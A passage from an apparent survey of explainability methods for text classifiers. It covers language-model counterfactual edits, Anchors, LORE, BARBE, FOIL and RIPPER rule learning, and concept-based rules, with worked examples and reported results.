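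An edit that fails to change BERT's prediction can still be informative. If the new sentence clearly no longer answers the question, the edit has exposed a fault in BERT. But if the language model's edit didn't change the correct label, BERT's prediction should have stayed the same. The percentages don't separate these cases. A high success rate can also be misleading, because gradients help CLOSS find words that affect BERT's prediction more than they would affect a reader's judgment.

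Later work shows the language model how the classifier responded and lets it try again. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) returns each failed edit with feedback, such as the classifier's confidence, LIME attributions or the language model's own criticism of the edit, and stops as soon as the decision changes. On news articles sorted by topic, a single attempt changed 16% to 42% of BERT's decisions, depending on the language model, while repeated attempts with feedback changed 73% to 98%. On SNLI's sentence pairs, the best rates were only 59% to 83%.

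The extra successes often required bigger changes. With Qwen3-32B on the news articles, the average similarity between the original and edited text fell from 0.86 to about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same. Attributions were not especially useful as feedback. Llama 3.3 70B changed 89% of the decisions when given only BERT's confidence, compared with 85% for LIME attributions and 86% for SHAP.

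Language models have similar trouble with their own decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models predict incomes, house prices and heart disease from short descriptions, then edit the descriptions to change their predictions. The descriptions had only two to four features, so the researchers could query every combination and find the smallest edit that worked.

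When the prompt gave no further instructions, the edits nearly always changed the prediction but were much larger than necessary. For example, when asked to raise a house's predicted price above $1,500,000, in 46% of cases OpenAI's o3 returned the largest house allowed. When the prompt asked for the smallest possible edit, the average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%. Newer models may do better, but a fluent and confident edit can't replace querying the classifier.

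An edit that changes the classifier's prediction may also change words that had no bearing on it. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) therefore also measures how many of the changes fall on words that people marked as evidence. This measure catches needless changes, but it would also penalise an edit that correctly revealed a classifier's reliance on a word people had not marked.

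### What people still have to supply

With a language model, nobody has to write a list of synonyms or edit each text by hand, but people still make many of the decisions. LIME-LLM uses one prompt for all tasks, with a description of the dataset inserted. Its developers refined these descriptions on 50 training texts per dataset and checked that the language model could distinguish between keeping and changing the class. They also supplied 30 labelled examples for each of SST-2 and CoLA to show what a useful highlight looks like.

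Such a description contains the kind of knowledge that an ontology would otherwise provide. For drug-related tweets, someone would have to tell the model that "smoke" may refer to a drug and that a neutral replacement should remove this sense. A mistake in the description would affect every explanation. Because the samples would be fluent, the mistake would also be harder to notice than the gaps that LIME leaves.

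Software can compare strings to check whether the language model copied the unmasked words, and query the classifier to check whether a sample meant to change the predicted class did so. A person or another language model has to judge whether a replacement is neutral or whether an edit changed the correct answer, and the second model may share the first one's mistakes. LIME-LLM uses 20 samples instead of LIME's 5,000, so a person can read them all in a few minutes.

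## Rule-based explanations and the size of the vocabulary

LIME, SHAP and LIME-LLM report one number per word, so they have to divide the effect of a phrase such as "not bad" between its words. A rule keeps the words together, as in "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the class is positive."

A rule consists of a class and one or more conditions that must all hold. With text, a condition usually requires a certain word to be present or absent. Two numbers describe how well a rule works:

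- precision is the share of the texts meeting the conditions that the classifier puts in the rule's class;
- coverage is the share of all texts that meet the conditions.

Adding a condition to a rule can raise or lower its precision but can never raise its coverage. Suppose 40 of 1,000 reviews contain both "not" and "bad", and a classifier labels 30 of them positive. A rule that predicts "positive" when both words are present has a precision of 75% and a coverage of 4%. If the rule also requires "terrible" to be absent, it might apply to only 32 reviews, 29 of them labeled positive. Precision then rises to 91%, and coverage falls to 3.2%.

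Some papers call these quantities confidence and support, including *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025), which explains language models that look up documents before answering. It also sets a stricter standard for explanations than most, requiring the model to give the stated output whenever an input meets the conditions, which amounts to a precision of 100%.

A rule's precision and coverage are calculated from different texts. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, give the example of a favourable restaurant review with the rule "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", which has a precision of 0.97 and a coverage of 0.12. The precision comes from altered copies of this one review, while the coverage comes from a collection of real reviews. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that, of the 12% of reviews that contain these words, the classifier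 classifies 97% as favourable. For example, "The food was not great and the service was bad, but the prices were fine" contains all four words but is not clearly favourable.

### How many rules there are to choose from

A local rule explains one decision and uses only the words of that text. A global rule describes how a classifier or a dataset behaves in general, so it can use any word in the vocabulary. The number of possible rules differs enormously between the two:

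| Distinct words | Possible pairs | Possible triples |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (a short review) | 190 | 1,140 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 166 million |
| 20,000 | about 200 million | 1.3 trillion |
| 70,000 | about 2.4 billion | 57 trillion |

These figures count only rules that require words to be present. If a rule can also require a word to be absent, each pair of words gives four rules and each triple gives eight.

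Most programs build a rule one condition at a time instead of trying every combination. With 70,000 words, they compare about 140,000 possible conditions at each step. This is feasible, but a large vocabulary still causes two problems.

The program needs a table with a row for each text and a column for each word. For 50,000 reviews and 70,000 words, the table has 3.5 billion entries, or 3.5 gigabytes at one byte each, before the program makes any working copies.

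A large vocabulary also produces many word combinations that seem to predict the class only by chance. Suppose half of the reviews are positive, and a million pairs of words unrelated to sentiment each occur in exactly ten reviews. About 2,000 of those pairs would occur in reviews of only one class by chance. Each would give a rule that has perfect precision on the training texts but doesn't help classify new ones.

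### How Anchors finds a local rule

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, who also created LIME, introduced Anchors in 2018 to explain single decisions with local rules. For text, each rule, called an anchor, is a set of words whose presence almost guarantees the classifier's decision.

1. Start with an empty rule and treat each word of the text as a candidate.
2. For each candidate rule, make altered copies of the text. Keep the rule's words, and replace every other word with the placeholder "UNK" with probability one half.
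3. Query the classifier and estimate the rule's precision as the share of copies that keep the original class.
4. Keep the best rule or rules, extend each by one more word, and test again.
5. Stop when a rule reaches a precision of 95%.

Among the rules that pass, Anchors should select the one with the largest coverage. Measuring coverage requires a collection of texts, which the user may not have, so the default code selects the shortest rule.

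A text of 20 words has 1,048,575 possible anchors. According to the documentation of Alibi, a library that includes Anchors, the number of candidates grows exponentially, so the program uses beam search, which extends only the most promising rules. Seldon's reference page for the search code, *alibi.explainers.anchors.anchor_base module*, gives a default beam size of one, so by default the search keeps a single rule at each step and tests only 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 = 74 candidates to find a four-word anchor. It can miss a good pair of words if neither looks promising alone.

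Anchors also saves queries by using KL-LUCB, a bandit algorithm, to choose which candidates to sample. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on each candidate's precision. It continues sampling candidates whose bounds still overlap and stops sampling those that are clearly worse.

As originally described, Anchors replaces words with similar ones of the same part of speech. Lopardo and colleagues report that the official code doesn't offer this option. By default, the code replaces words with "UNK", which they note produces meaningless sentences. It can also use replacements suggested by BERT.

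"Not bad" shows what a rule adds to a list of attributions. The invented classifier gave "not bad" a 0.7 probability of being positive, "not" 0.4 and "bad" 0.1. This example assumes that "UNK" acts like a missing word. If Anchors keeps only "not", half of the copies are "not bad" and half are "not", so the precision is 50%. Keeping only "bad" also gives 50%. Keeping both gives 100%, so Anchors returns the pair. LIME's attributions for the same text were +0.25 and −0.05, which don't show that the two words work together.

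### Which words end up in an anchor

Lopardo and colleagues analysed an idealised version of Anchors that tests every possible anchor. They proved that, for classifiers that use TF-IDF values, the resulting anchor never includes a word the classifier ignores. The official program can include such words because it estimates precision from samples and searches only some of the possible anchors.

Anchors can also leave out a word that the classifier requires. For example, a classifier might label a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", Anchors returns both words, but if "very" occurs five times in the review, it returns only "good".

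This happens because Anchors replaces each occurrence of a word separately, whereas LIME deletes all of them at once. With four copies of "very", all four disappear in 1 of 16 samples, so "good" alone has a precision of 93.75% and fails the test. With five copies, all disappear in only 1 of 32 samples, so the precision rises to 96.9% and "good" passes. Adding a fifth "very" therefore removes the word from the explanation, although the classifier hasn't changed. Lopardo and colleagues also observed this in the official program.

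For a linear classifier, the idealised version of Anchors picks words in order of their learned weight times their rarity factor from TF-IDF. It adds only words that support the decision and stops once the precision is high enough. The number of times a word occurs in the document doesn't affect its rank. Suppose "good" occurs three times and adds 1 to the score each time, while "superb" occurs once and adds 2. "Good" contributes more in total, but Anchors picks "superb" first because fixing one occurrence of "superb" does more to keep the decision from changing.

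The official program follows this order only loosely. Lopardo and colleagues compared its anchors with the words at the top of the predicted ranking for logistic classifiers on three sets of reviews. The average Jaccard index, which is 1 for identical sets, was 0.69 for restaurant reviews, 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for IMDB. For reviews that the classifier labelled positive with a probability below 0.75, the averages were higher, at 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59 respectively.

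Anchors is least predictable when the classifier is most certain. If a review is so favourable that removing half of its words hardly ever changes the decision, many different words reach 95% precision, and Anchors picks one more or less at random. The word it shows is still sufficient for the decision, but a reader may wrongly assume that it matters more than the others.

Lopardo and colleagues found similar results for feed-forward neural networks with 3 to 20 layers when they used the gradient in place of the linear weights. The average overlap was between 0.45 and 0.76, and was again higher for uncertain decisions. These networks used TF-IDF values, so the experiment doesn't cover transformers.

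### Anchors compared with LIME

In *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data*, Lopardo and Garreau (2022) ran LIME and Anchors on classifiers simple enough that the correct explanation was known. One classifier labels a review positive if it contains "good", or if it contains both "not" and "bad". For a review with all three words, LIME gives each a positive coefficient. Anchors returns only "good", the same explanation it gives for a classifier that checks only for "good".

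The anchor is correct because "good" is enough for a positive prediction, but it is incomplete because the review would still be classified as positive without that word. LIME is more useful here for learning what else could have produced the decision, and Anchors is more useful for finding a reliable condition.

They also measured how well each method finds the most important words of a logistic classifier. Since an anchor has no fixed length, they compared its words with an equal number of top-ranked words from LIME and from the classifier itself. They again scored agreement with the average Jaccard index.

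| | Restaurants | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, LIME | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Agreement, Anchors | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Seconds per text, LIME | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Seconds per text, Anchors | 0.19 | 3.83 | 33.87 |

The test suits LIME much better than Anchors. A logistic classifier adds up separate contributions from words, which LIME's linear surrogate can express, whereas Anchors isn't designed to rank words by importance. The score also ranks words by their total contribution, so Anchors scores lower because it ignores repetition. The running times are a more serious concern, since they show that even local rules become slow to compute on long texts, where there are more candidates and more anchors to tell apart.

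### Decision trees and the problem of columns

LORE, which Guidotti and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns local rules for data in tables. It generates altered records around the original one, using a search that mimics natural selection to get plenty from both classes. It then fits a decision tree to the classifier's predictions for these records. For a patient with a high predicted risk of stroke, the path through the tree might give the rule "blood pressure above 150 and age above 70". LORE also looks for nearby paths that lead to the other class, which can show that the predicted risk would be low if the blood pressure were 150 or less.

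This works because a patient's record has perhaps a dozen columns, and a record with a changed value usually still describes a possible patient. In a table of texts, every word in the vocabulary becomes a column. With 20,000 columns, a review of 20 words has at least 19,980 zeros. Setting each column to 0 or 1 at random would produce a text of about 10,000 unrelated words. Even a few random changes would add words such as "kidney" and "Tuesday" to a restaurant review.

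LORE can avoid this by altering only the columns for words that appear in the text. Its samples then resemble LIME's, and its rules can no longer include replacement words. For example, a rule could still state that the review would be positive without "rude", but not that it would be positive if "rude" were replaced with "friendly". Xspells instead builds its decision tree in a latent space, whose dimensions have no names that a reader could use.

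### Several rules for one decision

A path through a decision tree or an anchor gives one reason for a decision, but there may be several. *Using Associative Classifiers as a Surrogate for Explainability in Text Categorization* (Anik, 2023) presents BARBE for text, an explainer that returns a list of rules. It removes words at random, runs the black box on each sample to get its class, and learns which words and word combinations are associated with each class. It doesn't need probabilities, so it also works on classifiers that output only a label.

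Unlike LIME, BARBE always keeps at least one word in each sample. Anik found that 13% to 15% of LIME's samples for one example were empty. Empty samples are a problem only for short texts, because with LIME's default settings their expected share is one divided by the number of distinct words. For a review with 100 distinct words, it would be 1%.

One version of BARBE learns its rules with SigDirect. For each candidate rule, SigDirect computes the probability of seeing a link this strong between the words and the class if they were unrelated, and it normally rejects the rule if that probability exceeds 5%. The user therefore doesn't have to choose minimum values for support and confidence. But SigDirect needs a lot of memory and time when there are many words, so Anik used it only for short sentences.

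For "Get this wonderful story about success in life", which a support vector machine had labelled positive, BARBE gave these rules:

| If the text contains | Class | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| wonderful | positive | 100% |
| success | positive | 99% |
| wonderful, story | positive | 98.72% |
| success, life | positive | 97.29% |
| get | negative | 26.92% |

If every sample with "wonderful" is positive, then every sample with both "wonderful" and "story" must be positive too, so the confidences of 100% and 98.72% can't come from the same samples. The longer rule would also be redundant, since "wonderful" alone is enough. The rule for "get" is easy to misread, because a confidence of 27% means that the classifier called most samples with "get" positive.

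Anchors returned only "life" for the same sentence. Anik considers this a failure because "wonderful" and "success" are more obviously positive, but that is an argument about plausibility. LIME also put "life" among its two most important words, so the support vector machine may have relied on it.

For longer texts, BARBE replaces SigDirect with CFAR, which trains 100 rule learners on 30 words each and keeps the rules that many of them find. This limits each learner's vocabulary but makes combinations of words harder to find. If the words are assigned at random from a review with 200 distinct words, a given word goes to 15 of the 100 learners on average. A given pair goes to only about two, and a given triple probably to none. Since CFAR ranks rules by how many learners find them, single words have a large advantage over the combinations that make rules useful.

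Logic Explained Networks are neural networks whose outputs come with logical formulas. According to *Logic Explained Networks* (2021), they can explain their own predictions or those of a black box. In *Explainable Malware Detection with Tailored Logic Explained Networks* (2024), a local explanation joins the most relevant inputs with "and", and a global explanation joins the most frequent or most accurate local explanations with "or". One variant adds a local explanation only if it improves accuracy on separate data.

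The inputs must be things people understand. Words qualify, but each needs its own input, so developers must fix a vocabulary before training. Selecting the most relevant inputs shortens the formulas without shrinking the vocabulary. *Extending Logic Explained Networks to Text Classification* (2022) reports that the local formulas still tend to be noisy and wordy, and improves them by perturbing the input words. The improved explanations were more faithful than LIME's, and people in a survey found them more useful.

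### Learning rules over a whole vocabulary

*Rule by Rule* (Nössig, Hell and Moser, 2024) applies FOIL and RIPPER, two classic rule learners from the 1990s, to a full vocabulary. Both programs learn from labelled texts, not perturbed samples, and don't query a black box. Their rules replace a black box instead of explaining one. The programs could imitate a classifier if its predictions replaced the labels, but the table of texts and words would be just as large.

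FOIL begins with an empty rule and adds the condition with the highest gain:

gain = p₁ · [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))].

Here p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of texts inside and outside the rule's class that meet the rule so far, and p₁ and n₁ are those that still meet it with the new condition. Suppose FOIL is learning a rule for negative reviews from 100 negative and 100 positive ones. "Bad" occurs in 60 negative and 20 positive reviews, for a gain of about 35. "Atrocious" occurs in 5 negative reviews and no positive ones, for a gain of 5. FOIL picks "bad" and then looks for conditions that exclude the 20 positive reviews. When the rule is complete, FOIL sets aside the negative reviews it covers and learns another rule for the rest. RIPPER works similarly, but also checks each rule on separate texts and removes conditions that don't help.

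The IMDB collection contains 50,000 film reviews. Nössig and colleagues counted words and phrases of up to three words that occurred at least five times, which gave more than 70,000 features. RIPPER needed too much memory to run on all the features, so they cut its vocabulary to 20,000. FOIL could use them all but took 148.80 GiB of memory, several times as much as an ordinary laptop has.

Their remedy is to start with a small dictionary and enlarge it only when necessary.

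1. Begin with one eighth of the features, or about 8,750 of 70,000.
2. Learn one rule and measure its precision on separate validation texts.
3. If the precision is above 0.9, keep the rule and remove the texts of its class that it covers.
4. Otherwise, add the validation texts that the rule got wrong to the training texts, double the dictionary, and try again.
5. After five attempts, accept the last rule and record its low precision, so that users can ignore it.

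The idea is that a few common words can settle the easy cases, so fewer texts remain by the time the dictionary becomes large. The table compares the ordinary programs with the stepwise method.

| Texts | Learner | Memory in GiB, ordinary → stepwise | Accuracy, ordinary → stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | FOIL | 6.72 → 3.92 | 82.00% → 86.44% |
| Hate speech | RIPPER | 30.54 → 13.45 | 89.30% → 92.64% |
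| Reuters news | FOIL | 4.27 → 2.92 | 72.21% → 81.74% |
| Reuters news | RIPPER | 13.19 → 11.26 | 78.89% → 80.49% |
| IMDB | FOIL | 148.80 → 107.57 | 79.13% → 79.31% |
| IMDB | RIPPER, 20,000 features | 113.60 → 91.92 | 68.39% → 75.01% |

The method reduces memory use by between 15% and 56%, but 107.57 GiB is still a lot for a dataset of film reviews. The effect on running time is mixed. On the hate-speech data, FOIL's time fell from about 77 to 37 minutes, while RIPPER's rose from about 4 to 19 hours.

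Part of the higher accuracy must come from checking each rule and returning its mistakes to the training data, rather than from the dictionary. Nössig and colleagues also tried their method on tables of medical and other data, without enlarging any vocabulary, and accuracy rose in most cases, by up to 3.3 points. On IMDB, FOIL hardly improved, and its 79% accuracy is well below the 93.8% that BERT reached in tests by Gardner and colleagues, though those tests used different reviews.

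To close such gaps, Nössig and colleagues had earlier combined the two rule learners with a black box. When FOIL and RIPPER predict different classes, the black box determines the class, and the user sees a rule from whichever learner predicted the same one. This improves accuracy, but the rule is a justification found after the decision, and the black box may have reached the same class for a different reason.

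### Rules that don't reach far enough

A global rule can also fail because its words are too specific. One rule learned from the tweets in the hate-speech dataset is "if 'dumb' is present, the tweet is hate speech". It doesn't apply to "stupid", "moronic" or the misspelling "dum". Each of these needs its own rule and enough examples to learn it from. The rule also applies where it shouldn't, as in "dumb luck". Handling exceptions requires extra conditions, which make rules even narrower. For example, one rule classifies a tweet as harmless if it contains both "monkey" and "cute", to separate tweets about a visit to the zoo from racist uses of "monkey".

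A narrow rule can be a good explanation. If a classifier's output depends on "dumb" but not on "stupid", a rule about "dumb" alone describes it correctly. Anchors can't determine whether this is the case, because it never replaces "dumb" with "stupid".

Reducing the vocabulary makes the problem worse in technical fields. Nössig and colleagues worked with a German health insurer to classify nearly a million items from dental bills by type of service, for example to separate material costs from other costs. To limit memory use, they kept only the 8,000 most common words and phrases for FOIL and 3,000 for RIPPER. A technical term that occurs in 50 items could be enough to classify all 50, yet it would be among the first terms removed. Nössig and colleagues suggest that experts could compile the starting dictionary, which would protect such terms but require more human work.

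The insurer prefers no prediction to a wrong one, so the dental bills also show how precision trades off against reach. Users can ignore all rules whose precision on the validation data was too low. With the stepwise version of FOIL, this had the following effect:

| Minimum precision of a rule | Items classified | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| none | 232,476 | 75.5% |
| 0.6 | 155,634 | 91.8% |
| 0.8 | 144,099 | 94.3% |
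| 0.9 | 119,635 | 96.7% |

At the strictest setting, the rules correctly classify about half of the test items, and most of the rest need a person or another program. That can work well for an insurer, but it is harder to justify an explainer that leaves cases unexplained, because the people who most want an explanation may have unusual cases.

Local rules avoid part of this problem. An anchor can use even the rarest technical term if it occurs in the text, and the search is small enough to run for each decision. But a rule built from one text's words is likely to apply to few other texts, so a user who has read ten anchors may still be unable to predict the classifier's next decision.

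### Rules about concepts instead of words

Replacing words with concepts reduces the number of possible rules and lets each rule cover more texts. The concept "the tweet insults someone's intelligence" covers "dumb", "stupid" and "moronic". With four concepts, there are only six pairs. The concepts can come from an ontology or an expert, and recent methods often get them from a language model.

*Beyond Attribution* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2024) adapts Anchors, LORE and LIME in this way with a framework called UnCLE. For a film review, a language model first lists concepts that a professional reviewer would consider relevant to the verdict. Another model then rewrites the review so that some concepts are present and others absent, and the original explainer learns from the classifier's outputs as usual. The result might be a rule such as "if the review praises the acting and the plot, the class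 is positive".

The coverage of Anchors rose from 3–5% to 23–25% on film reviews and fake news, with BERT and DeepSeek-V3 as classifiers. Its precision rose by an average of 13 points across the text, image and combined tasks.

Liu and colleagues measured coverage only on altered versions of the text being explained, so the rise in coverage does not show that the rules apply to more new texts. If each word has a one-half probability of staying, a rule of four words applies to about 6% of the samples and a rule of five words to about 3%. The low coverage of ordinary Anchors may therefore be mostly due to the length of its rules. Rules about concepts plausibly also apply to more new reviews, but testing this would require a collection of real ones.

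Nobody can check a concept-based rule by searching for words, because someone has to judge whether a review "praises the acting", and people or models may disagree in borderline cases. In tests of UnCLE, DeepSeek-V3 produced the requested combination of concepts in 94.7% to 98.1% of cases. For the reviews and the news, GPT-4o both extracted the concepts and checked the results, so the check could have missed errors in how GPT-4o interpreted the concepts. An error rate of 5% is also as large as the share of exceptions Anchors allows. Each sample requires a call to a generative model, which adds to the running time.

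Liu and colleagues also tested whether people could use the rules to predict a classifier's decisions. When the 18 participants expected the decision to stay the same, they were right 72% of the time with the concept version of Anchors and 64% with concept attributions. All the tests used images, so they don't show whether people interpret concepts in text consistently.

Other recent work learns global rules about meaning. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*, a 2026 paper, produces rulebooks that a language model applies to long documents. One rule predicts that a conference will reject a paper if its reviewers mention limited novelty or missing comparisons, unless nobody recommends rejection and the faults are fixable. This rule covers many wordings that a word-based learner would have to list separately, but its result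 depends a lot on how the model interprets "fixable". If no rule applies, the program returns a default answer, "accept" for these papers, so the user gets a decision without a positive reason for it.

Experts can define the concepts more strictly. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026), they specify visual features, such as pollen on a bee's hind legs, and write the rules that combine them. The method assumes that every image satisfies exactly one rule. That is reasonable for identifying species from a fixed list, but reviews and complaints rarely fit exactly one category.

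Another approach builds rules from the features that a network has learned, which requires neither experts nor a list of concepts. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) does this for the attention layers of language models. Some of the rules are easy to read, such as one by which "Vancouver" followed later by "speaks" promotes "English". But others lead to internal features that have no formal description. The paper suggests describing these features with examples of texts that activate them, which leaves readers to work out what the examples have in common.
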